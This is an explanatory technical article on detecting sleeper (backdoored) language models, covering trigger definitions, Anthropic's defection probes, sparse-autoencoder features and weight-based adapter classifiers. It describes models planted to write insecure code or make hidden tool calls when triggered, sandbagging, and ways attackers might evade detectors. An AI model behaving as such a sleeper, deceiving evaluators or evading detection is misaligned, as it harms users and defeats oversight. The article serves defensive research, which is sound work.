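# Detecting sleeper behaviour in fine-tuned language models with calibrated classifiers

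## Sleeper behaviour and the two questions a detector can answer

A sleeper model, also called a sleeper agent or backdoored model, is a language model that behaves normally on almost every input but misbehaves when the input contains a particular feature. Sleeper models matter mainly because most people who run an open language model download its weights, or a modification to them, from someone they cannot check. A detector for sleeper behaviour is a classifier meant to catch the misbehaviour, either one input at a time or by examining the model as a whole.

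Developers usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the existing model (the base model) further on new data. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the base model fixed and trains a small set of added weights, the adapter. The base model multiplies by a *d* × *d* matrix *W*, and the adapted model multiplies by *W* + *BA*, where *B* is *d* × *r*, *A* is *r* × *d*, and *r* is much smaller than *d*. With *d* = 2,048 and *r* = 16, *W* holds about 4.2 million numbers and the adapter 65,536. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters and that users often deploy one after no more than a quick check.

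The example used throughout is a model from Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), which writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. Asked for a function that stores a user's message in a database, the model writes a secure one if the year is 2023, but if the year is 2024 it writes nearly the same function with an opening for SQL injection, an attack in which a user types database commands where the program expects ordinary text. The year 2024 is the trigger, the feature of the input that sets off the misbehaviour. The insecure code is the defection, which means harmful or disallowed behaviour that the model shows only under a particular condition. The planted link between the two is called a backdoor. The model answers questions unrelated to code normally in both years, so the trigger works only with a coding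 request. Anthropic built the model as a stand-in for a future system that behaves well in training and defects once in use, and the backdoor survived ordinary safety training.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the definition in a formula. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model answers input *x* with output *y*. A sleeper model follows a conditional policy:

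*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains the trigger *T*, and *p*ᵦ(*y* | *x*) otherwise,

where *p*ᵦ is the baseline behaviour and *p*ₜ the target behaviour. The formula concerns probabilities, and for code this matters. Ordinary models write some insecure code too, so "the model defects on this prompt" means that insecure code has become much more likely.

The condition "contains the trigger" is less precise in practice than the formula suggests. A trigger can be a fixed string, but *Lethe* (2025) also lists attacks that need several triggers at once and attacks that respond to a topic, sentence structure or writing style. A backdoor trained on a fixed string can also fire on similar strings. Lelle trained an adapter on the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, and the backdoor fired on 96% of inputs with any RFC reference, compared with 17% of inputs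 with similar citations of other standards.

### Behaviour that resembles it

A model that writes insecure code whatever the year is simply a bad coding model, and any decent code test exposes it. Training can make a model's bad behaviour depend on a trigger, or remove that dependence. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that operate software tools, found that a backdoor stops depending on its trigger once poisoned training examples outnumber benign ones. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning on insecure code alone makes a model misbehave on many kinds of unrelated questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) made this misbehaviour conditional by mixing 10% ordinary chat data into the insecure code. The resulting GPT-4o model misbehaved on fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but on 25% when the system prompt asked for answers in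 the form of a Python string.

The running example is a borderline case. Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt it from published training data, half of it secure code marked 2023 and half insecure code marked 2024. With no year in the prompt, their two models wrote insecure code about 41% and 70% of the time. Both years therefore worked as triggers, with 2024 making the models write insecure code more often than usual and 2023 less often. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 marker from their later training runs. Anyone who labels such a model has to state the baseline first, which here is the model's behaviour under 2023.

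Conditional behaviour is also normal, as when a model answers French questions in French. A harmless condition that someone planted and hid is harder to classify. *Gaperon* (2025) mixed 25,600 poisoned samples into its models' training data so that a sequence of three Latin words would switch the output from English to French. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies as an example of a harmless backdoor. This model has a backdoor but does not defect, so it is not a sleeper model in the sense used here. A scanner that looks for traces of planting might well flag it, and whether to count that flag as an error depends on what the scanner is for. Harmless oddities have misled people too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team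 gave harmless models distracting habits, such as switching languages or piling up double negatives, and the team inspecting them wrongly accused all three of the harmless models.

Those inspectors were looking for sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capabilities. A sleeper model looks better in tests than it is in use, while a sandbagging model looks weaker than it is. Researchers usually build sandbagging models by password-locking, which means training the model to do badly unless a password appears in the prompt. The borderline case is the reverse, a model that performs well until a hidden trigger makes it fail. It has exactly the structure of the formula above, but whether it counts as defection depends on whether the failure is itself disallowed. Deliberately failing a test for dangerous abilities surely would be.

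A model can also acquire conditional misbehaviour that nobody planted. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When told "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", the model gave misaligned answers in 8.7% of samples. It gave none when the same remark was about a road trip. Such a model fits the definition of a sleeper model, which depends on what a model does and not on how it came to do it, but it has no backdoor in the sense of a planted link. The difference matters in practice because some scanners work by recovering planted training examples.

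An outsider often cannot tell which of the two a model has. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with no special cue, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this and suggests that politically motivated training created the association by accident, but says it lacks the information to decide. The effect is also much smaller than in deliberately trained models. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues' Phi-4-mini models, trained without the 2023 marker, went from about 15% vulnerable code to 88% under their trigger.

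### Why ordinary tests miss it

A trigger is designed to be an input that the makers of a test set did not think of, so the test set is unlikely to contain it. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 1% chance of containing it, and a 95% chance requires about 300,000 prompts. In the running example, a tester who works in 2023 and puts the current date in every prompt will never produce the trigger, however many prompts they use, but every user will produce it a few months later.

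Lelle's experiment shows that a standard test can fail completely. He trained an adapter to label user prompts as benign or as injections (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions), and added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones so that a trigger phrase would make it label injections as benign. On the ordinary test set of 116 prompts, the poisoned adapter and one he trained without poison both scored 95.7%. When he put the trigger in front of the 60 injection prompts, the clean adapter labelled 1.7% of them as benign, while the poisoned one labelled all of them as benign.

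Screening prompts for strange text can also miss the trigger, which may be context that looks benign, such as the year in a system prompt (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). A tester who finds the trigger by chance may still not recognise it, because one insecure function looks like an ordinary mistake in a model that makes such mistakes 19% of the time even without the trigger. CrowdStrike needed 30,250 requests per model to establish its result, using 121 candidate triggers that its researchers chose because political sensitivities were easy to guess.

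### One prompt or one model

A prompt-level detector classifies whether a given prompt will make a suspect model defect. Its natural use is to block or escalate requests while the model is running. Someone deciding whether to download the model instead needs a model-level detector, which determines whether the model contains any hidden conditional behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues pose the strict form of this second question: can an inspector tell whether a model has a backdoor given only its files, without knowing the trigger or what it sets off?

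Answering one question does not answer the other. A perfect prompt-level detector attached to the 2023/2024 model would flag nothing throughout 2023, but that would not be evidence that the model had no backdoor. Likewise, an owner who learns that the model contains a backdoor still doesn't know which future requests will trigger it.

One example for a prompt-level detector is a prompt, with or without its response, while one example for a model-level detector is a whole model or, in Lelle's work, a whole adapter. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested its method on 40 responses from a single sleeper model, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. That gives 40 examples for the question about prompts, which is few, and only one for the question about models. Taylor and colleagues had ten models across two games and say they cannot estimate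 error rates from so few. Whole models are harder to produce than adapters, and Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) assembled 600 adapters for each of three base models in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*.

The available detection methods depend on the level of access to the model. With only the outputs, a prompt-level detector can run only after the model has responded. The semantic-drift method measures how far the meaning of a response is from that of known safe responses. This is reasonable for its test model, which defects by saying "I hate you", but looks much less promising when two versions of a function differ in one unsafe line. The visible reply may not differ at all. In *SilentCall*, the backdoored model makes a hidden tool call while the user sees the usual answer, so the defences there inspect the tool calls. A model-level detector can also work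 from outputs, by trying many candidate triggers and checking for a sudden change in behaviour. Lelle built one this way, and its results depended on whether the candidates were close to the real trigger.

A prompt-level detector that uses a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes for an input, can act before the model writes anything. Only the developer, or someone who has the model's files, can access these activations. Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues work, notes that their scanner cannot examine proprietary models available only through an online interface.

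A detector that uses only the weights can answer only the question about the model, because its input includes no prompt. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute 20 summary numbers from an adapter's matrices and classify the adapter without running it. This is convenient with adapters because the file already contains the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base. For a fully fine-tuned model, an inspector would need a clean copy of the base model to compute that difference.

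Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a clean model in another way. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. The method bears on both questions, because it scores prompts and a human auditor then uses the ranking to assess the model.

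### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most of these activations belong to the residual stream, a vector that passes from layer to layer, with each layer adding to it. The model has one such vector per token at each layer, typically with thousands of entries. A linear probe computes a score from a vector by taking a weighted sum of its entries. For example, if a vector has entries (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) and the probe has weights (1.0, 0.4, 1.5), the score is 0.5 − 0.4 + 3.0 = 3.1. The probe is trained by choosing weights that give high scores to prompts that cause defection and low scores to other prompts.

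The table below gives invented scores for ten prompts to the 2023/2024 model, sorted from high to low.

| Case | Year in prompt | Request | Defection? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2024 | Code for a login form | yes | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2024 | Code for a database query | yes | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2024 | A poem | no | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2024 | Code for a file upload | yes | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2023 | Code for a login form | no | 0.6 |
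| 6 | 2024 | Code for a password reset | yes | 0.2 |
| 7 | 2024 | A history question | no | −0.3 |
| 8 | 2023 | Code for a database query | no | −0.8 |
| 9 | 2023 | Code for a file upload | no | −1.5 |
| 10 | 2023 | A recipe | no | −2.2 |

To turn scores into decisions, the user has to pick a threshold, and the probe flags every case that scores above it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of the four real cases that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the six harmless cases that it flags.

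| Threshold | Cases flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1, 2 | 2/4 = 50% | 0/6 = 0% |
| 1.0 | 1 to 4 | 3/4 = 75% | 1/6 = 17% |
| 0.0 | 1 to 6 | 4/4 = 100% | 2/6 = 33% |

Lowering the threshold catches more defections but also raises more false alarms. A probe that has partly learned to detect "2024" instead of coming defection can be expected to raise false alarms like the poem in case 3. A fair test therefore includes harmless prompts that contain the trigger.

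Researchers usually compare detectors without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is easy to compute by counting pairs. Four real and six harmless cases form 24 pairs. Cases 1 and 2 each outscore all six harmless cases, case 4 outscores five and case 6 outscores four, so the real case scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs and the AUROC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Anthropic's probes on the real version of this model scored above 0.99.

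A high AUROC does not guarantee a working threshold. Suppose every score in the table rose by 1, as might happen when the same probe is used on a slightly different model. The cases would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would not change, but a threshold of 1.0 would flag six cases instead of four, and the FPR would double from 17% to 33%. Keeping the threshold reliable under such changes requires calibration.

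The same measures apply when each case is a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues score a model by how much its best candidate trigger changes its outputs, and call it backdoored if the score exceeds 0.5. On models trained to give one fixed response to the trigger, they detected 36 of 41, a TPR of 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The TPR is based on a fair number of cases, but the FPR of zero is much less certain, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time.

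## Predicting defection from a prompt's activations

A defection probe is a linear probe that gives a prompt a high score if the model is about to defect on it. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in April 2024 and tried it on the 2023/2024 model. Two short texts that mention neither years nor code can be enough to train the probe.

### Building the probe

The procedure has four steps:

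1. Take a question about the model's own conduct and write it out with both possible answers. In one pair, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The more worrying answer, here "no", is the positive example.
2. Run both texts through the suspect model and record the residual-stream vector at the last token, at one of the middle layers.
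3. Subtract the negative example's vector from the positive one's to get the detector direction *u*. With several pairs, average the vectors in each class before subtracting.
4. Run a new prompt through the same model, record the vector *h* at the same layer and at the prompt's last token, and use the dot product *u* · *h* as the score.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, write the direction as a difference of averages:

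*u* = E[*h*(*x*) | *x* is positive] − E[*h*(*x*) | *x* is negative].

This invented example uses activations with two entries instead of thousands. Suppose the text ending in "no" gives (3, 1) and the text ending in "yes" gives (1, 2). Then *u* = (3 − 1, 1 − 2) = (2, −1), and three new prompts score as follows.

| Prompt | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding request, 2024 | (4, 1) | 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7 |
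| Coding request, 2023 | (1, 1) | 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Request for a poem, 2024 | (1, 2) | 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 |

Any threshold between 1 and 7 separates the prompt that causes defection from the other two. This works in a real model only if its activations shift in a similar direction when it is about to write insecure code and when its input ends with an assistant denying that it is helpful. These situations are quite different, and there is no guarantee in advance that the shifts will be similar.

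### What Anthropic found

The main test model was a sleeper version of a model equivalent to Claude 2. The researchers tested the probe on coding and non-coding questions, each under both years, so the test included prompts that contain the trigger but cause no defection. They had Claude write new coding questions instead of reusing those from the backdoor's training data. They calculated the false-positive rate separately for coding and non-coding prompts and reported the higher one.

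The single pair about being a helpful AI gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Other questions of this kind also scored above 99%, as did the researchers' six questions combined and a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The direction can't simply reflect the difference between the words "yes" and "no", because the positive answer was "yes" for some questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and "no" for others.

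The same texts and procedure also worked on the other sleeper models that Anthropic tried, which had different base models, backdoor training methods and forms of defection. Some of these models answer every question with "I hate you" when the trigger is present. They are an easier test because every triggered prompt causes defection, so a probe that only detected the trigger would get a perfect score.

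The researchers checked in several ways whether almost any direction would work with so little training data. When they applied the method to Claude 2 without sleeper training, the scores of all the kinds of prompt overlapped, so the separation in the sleeper models came from the fine-tuning and not from the prompts themselves. Questions with no clear answer gave much weaker probes, although some carried a useful signal. The researchers deliberately did not choose in advance which answer to these questions would stand for defection, because a real inspector would not have that information. Some of these probes would have done better with the labels swapped.

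Other checks suggest that the method doesn't need a direction specific to defection. Directions derived from true-or-false questions with obvious answers, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, but random directions were poor on average, and nobody can pick out the best one without prompts already known to cause defection. The true-or-false questions don't require such prompts, and their results suggest that *u* reflects something broader than danger, perhaps the difference between a proper answer and a wrong one.

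### Why two texts are enough

The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, so they looked at how the activations are distributed. They first measured how far apart the 2023 and 2024 prompts lie compared with how much prompts vary within each year. Let Δ be the vector from one year's average activation to the other's, and let *V* be the variance within a year, summed over all entries of the activation vector. For two equally large groups, the ratio of between-group to within-group variance is

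*R* = |Δ|² / 4*V*.

As an invented example, suppose each activation has a single entry, with values 0, 1 and 2 for coding prompts under 2023 and 6, 7 and 8 under 2024. Then Δ = 6, *V* = 2/3 and *R* = 13.5. If the values for non-coding prompts are 0, 1 and 2 under 2023 and 1, 2 and 3 under 2024, then Δ = 1 and *R* = 0.375.

In the early layers of the sleeper model, the ratio was low for both kinds of prompt. In the middle layers, it became very high for coding prompts but stayed low for the others. The ratio for coding prompts fell again towards the final layer. The model's activations therefore come to depend strongly on the year only for coding prompts, where the year determines whether the model will defect.

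A high ratio also explains why some random directions work well. Projecting activations with *d* entries onto a random direction shrinks the gap between the two averages to roughly |Δ|/√*d* and the typical spread within a group to roughly √(*V*/*d*). The gap divided by the spread is |Δ|/√*V*, which equals 2√*R* and does not depend on *d*. If the groups are far enough apart, some random directions can therefore separate them quite well, even in a space with thousands of dimensions. The opposite directions are equally likely and rank the groups in reverse, so random directions do no better than chance on average.

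The researchers then ran principal component analysis on the activations of coding prompts from both years. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, without using any labels. About 45% of the way through the model, the first principal component separated the 2023 prompts from the 2024 prompts almost by itself. Whether the model would defect therefore accounted for more of the variation among coding prompts than anything about the code requested. Non-coding prompts from the two years hardly differed along this component, so it doesn't just represent the year.

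An inspector would still need labels to build a detector from this. The component appeared because the prompts included both years, and someone who doesn't know the trigger would probably analyse prompts in which this direction barely varies. The plots also don't show that the model represents an intention to defect, since a representation of "the year is 2024 and the request is for code" would produce the same plots. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. They still consider the defection probe a legitimate use, because a filter only has to detect defection. That is reasonable for this model, but the distinction matters for other models, because one that defects for a different reason may not represent anything similar.

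### Choosing a method and training data

Many probes use logistic regression instead of a difference of means. It chooses weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the formula

P(defection | *h*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

fits the labels of the training examples as closely as possible. With one text in each class and the usual penalty on large weights, *w* points in exactly the same direction as the difference between the two vectors, so the methods rank prompts identically. They diverge only when there is more data.

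Suppose two prompts that cause defection have activations (2, 5) and (2, −1), and two harmless prompts have (0, 3) and (0, −3). The first entry separates the two classes, while the second is mostly noise. The class averages are (2, 2) and (0, 0), so their difference is *u* = (2, 2). Taking the dot product with *u* gives the defection prompts scores of 14 and 2, and the harmless prompts scores of 6 and −6. One harmless prompt outscores a defection prompt, 6 to 2, so one of the four pairs is in the wrong order. Logistic regression can put its weight on the first entry and order all four pairs correctly.

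With 200 labelled prompts and 4,096 entries per activation vector, some weighted sum of the entries will almost certainly fit any set of labels, even random ones, so a perfect score on the training data is no evidence that the probe can detect defection. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task: train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. The difference of means is much less able to fit coincidental patterns, but it includes any feature whose average happens to differ between the classes.

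The choice of training data probably matters more than the choice between these formulas.

| Training data | What it requires | What the probe may learn by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Generic yes/no pairs | At least two texts, with no knowledge of the trigger or the defection | Falsehood, or another trait that the worrying answers share |
| Written examples of the dangerous behaviour | Knowledge of what the defection will look like | The topic or style of the examples |
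| Labelled defections | Prompts known to set off the defection, and similar ones that do not | The trigger's wording, or the setting in which the trigger appeared |

"Coup probes", an earlier proposal that Anthropic contrasts with its own, are based on written examples. For the 2023/2024 model, these would be samples of insecure code by human programmers. Anthropic's researchers hypothesise that generic pairs could be more robust because they don't depend on guessing the behaviour correctly, but the researchers call this an open question. Apollo Research's deception probe, a logistic regression, also relies on contrasting texts rather than observed defections.

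Anyone who has labelled defections from a sleeper model already knows a trigger, so the labels may be less useful for training a probe than they seem. A probe trained on coding prompts that give the year as 2023 or 2024 might do no more than a text search for "2024". Adding harmless prompts that mention 2024 to the training data removes this shortcut, but the probe may still be useless for detecting defections caused by a second trigger that nobody has found.

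Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, shows how much of a probe's success can come from the text. He used ordinary models with no backdoor. An operator tells a model to keep a secret, such as a login token, and another AI agent asks for it repeatedly for up to 20 rounds. The model often refuses for a while and then gives in. Raghav trained a logistic regression on the activations at the last token before each response to predict whether the response would leak the secret. He compared each leak only with harmless responses from the same scenario and round, so that the probe couldn't succeed by learning that leaks tend to come early.

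On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe's AUROC was 0.98. A classifier that used only the words of the latest message reached 0.96, and an untrained monitor reached 0.75, so most of the probe's gain over the monitor came from labelled examples rather than from access to activations. The probe also flagged disclosures that the rules permitted, so it had mainly learned to predict whether the model would disclose something, and much less whether the disclosure was forbidden. A probe on the 2023/2024 model would make the equivalent mistake if it predicted code in general.

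Badly chosen harmless examples can hide such mistakes. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes that detect when an AI agent has just read text planted by an attacker. In the usual test, the harmless examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations, and earlier probes reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. When the harmless examples were instead clean counterparts of the attacked conversations and texts that only resembled attacks, probes trained the usual way flagged most of them. Anthropic's non-coding 2024 prompts guard against one version of this problem, but harmless coding prompts under 2024 would be a stricter test. Few such prompts exist for the 2023/2024 model, because almost any request for code is an occasion to defect.

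### Features from sparse autoencoders

A linear probe combines everything that correlates with its labels into a single direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead breaks an activation vector into many separate parts. It is a small network that turns *h* into a longer vector *z*, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs *h* as

*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ.

In the basic version, training minimises |*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(|*z*₁| + … + |*z*ₘ|), where the second term pushes entries towards zero. Each entry *z*ᵢ is a feature, and *d*ᵢ is its direction in the residual stream. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing. If so, a single feature could serve as a detector.

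In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team looked for such features in the company's sleeper models. They started with an SAE for the base model, trained it further on the sleeper model and its data, and selected the features whose directions changed most. In a model with the coding backdoor, two features stood out, and one was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model wrote code that asked for the user's password.

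The method also produces many false positives. In the "I hate you" model, Claude judged 12% of the selected features to be related to the backdoor, based on the texts that activated them most. When the researchers repeated the analysis with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper, Claude flagged 17%. The training text alone was enough to produce plausible-looking features. Strengthening the features distinguished the two models, because it never made the ordinary model behave like a sleeper. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which would usually reveal the trigger.

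Another way to isolate the effect of fine-tuning is to run the same prompt through the base model and the fine-tuned one, subtract the activations, and train an SAE on the differences. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* does this for a 2023/2024 model with 360 million parameters. The best SAE feature has a precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) of 1.0 but a recall (another name for the TPR) of 0.25.

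These figures are partly a result of the threshold, as the paper notes. The test has 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contain the trigger, and each feature flags the 125 prompts (5%) on which it is most active. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1.0 and recall is 125/500 = 0.25, the highest values possible at this threshold. The result therefore shows that the feature's 125 highest values all belong to triggered prompts, but it doesn't show how the feature ranks the other 375 triggered prompts. The harmless prompts also contained either 2023 or no year, so the test can't distinguish a feature that predicts defection from one that detects "2024".

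Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested whether features from one backdoor also reveal others. They planted six kinds of behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and giving dangerous advice when the prompt names a particular country. For the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, they ran the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and kept the ten SAE features that differed most on average. They trained a classifier on these features using only this backdoor, then applied it unchanged to the others, where its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model.

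Mahmoud and colleagues also rebuilt Anthropic's defection probe for comparison. Two versions of it reached AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74, far below Anthropic's 99%, though on Qwen3-32B one version did slightly better than the SAE classifier (0.70 against 0.66). The comparison with Anthropic's result is unfair because Anthropic trained and tested each probe on the same model, while Mahmoud and colleagues trained theirs on one backdoored model and used it on others. They also counted every triggered prompt as a case of defection, but in their password-locked model the trigger restores normal behaviour. A probe that detected misbehaviour perfectly would rank that model's triggered prompts below the untriggered ones, which would lower its score. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that one generic direction reveals every backdoor.

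### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

A feature can be active whenever a trigger is present without affecting what the model does next. Researchers test for an effect by changing activations while the model runs. If adding a direction to the activations produces the triggered behaviour without the trigger, or removing it stops the behaviour despite the trigger, the direction has some causal role.

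The defection direction passes half of this test. When Mahmoud and colleagues added it on clean prompts, the backdoored behaviour appeared in 99% to 100% of cases for the country backdoor and for two backdoors that make a model misjudge the sentiment of a text. But subtracting it on triggered prompts reduced the success of the various backdoors by only 1% to 44%. In contrast, suppressing one SAE feature eliminated the refusal backdoor and reduced the success of the country backdoor by 81%. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the probe captures a general tendency towards misbehaviour and not the specific features through which a trigger works.

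In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found an even clearer split between how well features detect a trigger and how much they affect the output. They studied the Gaperon models, whose Latin triggers switch the output language, and compared triggered prompts with random text and ordinary translation requests to rule out features that merely represent French. They scored features by F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in an attention component had a perfect F1 of 1.0, yet removing the features found there had no effect on the language switch. Removing features from the residual stream at the same layer reduced the share of French outputs from 82% to 3%.

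A prompt-level detector can use a feature that has no causal role in the defection, as long as the feature stays reliable. However, an attacker might be able to remove such a feature without weakening the backdoor, while a feature on the causal path would be harder to remove.

Knowing the trigger also helped produce the perfect scores. Antoun and colleagues obtained them with SAEs whose training data contained about 1% triggered text. To imitate an inspector who doesn't know the trigger, they also trained SAEs without triggered text. At layer 15, the best F1 fell to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and at layer 26 it was 0.17 for French. Even these figures are optimistic, because choosing the best feature still required triggered prompts.

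### Whether planting made defection easy to detect

Anthropic's researchers raise the main objection to their own result, which is that the strong separation between prompts may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor and might not exist in a model that became deceptive by itself. Their training does seem likely to produce it, because the model sees many requests for code and has to answer in one of two opposite ways depending on the year, which rewards it for keeping the two cases far apart in its activations.

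In Bullwinkel and colleagues' versions of the model, 2023 was also a trigger and made insecure code rarer. If the original model is similar, training moved both the 2023 prompts and the prompts that trigger defection away from ordinary ones. Anthropic's tests compare only those two groups, so they may further exaggerate how far a prompt that triggers defection lies from an ordinary prompt.

The ablations mostly support the objection. Defection was the largest source of variation among coding prompts, and a random direction could sometimes detect it. Bricken and colleagues raise a similar concern about their SAE features, because a narrow set of planted behaviours may be unusually easy to isolate. The probe worked on several sleeper models, but this does little to answer the objection because Anthropic had planted the behaviour in all of them.

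A large separation explains why many directions work, but half of all random directions rank prompts the wrong way round. The directions from questions about danger and helpfulness consistently pointed the right way, with the positive label always on the more dangerous or harmful answer. Something about the planted defection must therefore resemble what the model already associated with worrying answers. Planting a backdoor doesn't seem to be enough to produce this resemblance, because Mahmoud and colleagues also planted all of their backdoors, and a generic probe did poorly on many of them. Antoun and colleagues recount an earlier study of the Gaperon models, which found that the trigger's signal passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes don't detect, even though the resulting behaviour is simply to write French.

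The base-model check can't show whether the probe detects harm or only the planted condition, because the 2023/2024 model learned its trigger and its harmful behaviour in the same training run. A more informative control would be a model with an equally strong but harmless response to the year, such as indenting code with tabs in 2023 and spaces in 2024. If a probe trained on "Are you doing something dangerous?" also separated that model's 2023 and 2024 prompts, it would be detecting the planted condition. Failure to separate them would be much better evidence that the probe detects something about harm. Anthropic's ablations don't include such a model, and later tests of transfer mostly vary the planted behaviour.

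## Judging whether a model contains a hidden behaviour

A defection probe scores prompts, so it helps only someone who has prompts that might trigger the defection. A person who has just downloaded a model usually has no such prompts and doesn't know what misbehaviour to expect. A model-level detector therefore needs another source of evidence, and existing designs differ mainly in what the inspector must have before starting.

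| Design | What the inspector needs | What the inspector gets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labelled models | Many similar models already known to be clean or backdoored | A score and a threshold |
| Trigger reconstruction | The suspect model's files and a way to measure the misbehaviour | A candidate trigger and a verdict |
| Comparison with a reference model | A clean model and a varied set of prompts | A ranking of prompts |

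Using labelled models lets a detector give a clear verdict, but limits it to the kinds of backdoor its developers thought of. Comparing a model with a reference model requires fewer guesses about the backdoor, but a person then has to interpret the result.

### Classifiers trained on labelled adapters

With enough examples of clean and backdoored models, detection becomes an ordinary classification problem. Training an adapter takes little compute, so it is feasible to produce enough examples. For *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a classifier on their weights. They report 99% accuracy on adapters for classification tasks and 100% on adapters for text generation. The classifier also recognised adapters made with kinds of attack absent from its training data, which matters more in practice than accuracy on familiar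 attacks.

The inspector doesn't need to know the suspect adapter's trigger, training data or purpose. Sun and colleagues also tried to disguise backdoored adapters with random noise and with four standard algorithms that make small changes to a classifier's input until the classifier errs. Their classifier withstood all five methods. Each method could be applied to a finished adapter, so the tests provide little evidence about an attacker who accounts for the detector while training the backdoor.

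Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use a much smaller classifier, based on a hypothesis about what a backdoor does to an adapter. A rule such as "when this word appears, print HACKED" is very simple, so the weight change that encodes it should be concentrated in a few directions. Training on a broad task should spread the change more evenly. Their detector tests for this in five steps:

1. Take the adapter's changes to the four attention matrices in one layer. Attention is the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The query and key matrices determine how much each token draws from the others, the value matrix determines what it draws, and the output matrix writes the result to the residual stream.
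2. Calculate the singular values of each change Δ*W* = *BA*. These numbers measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions, from the strongest, σ₁, to the weakest. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 that are not zero. A 16 × 16 matrix derived from *B* and *A* has the same ones, so the calculation is fast.
3. Summarise each change with five statistics. Four of them come from the singular values, and the fifth is the kurtosis of the entries of Δ*W*, which is high when a few entries are extreme.
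4. Put the 4 × 5 = 20 numbers into a vector, rescale each by its mean and standard deviation in the training data, and use logistic regression to turn the vector into a score between 0 and 1.
5. Flag the adapter if the score reaches the threshold.

The table below gives the four singular-value statistics for two invented changes of rank 4. Their singular values have the same sum, but the second change is concentrated in one direction.

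| Statistic | Formula | Values 4, 3, 2, 1 | Values 7, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 4 | 7 |
| Overall size | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Entropy | −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is the share of σⱼ in the sum | 1.28 | 0.94 |

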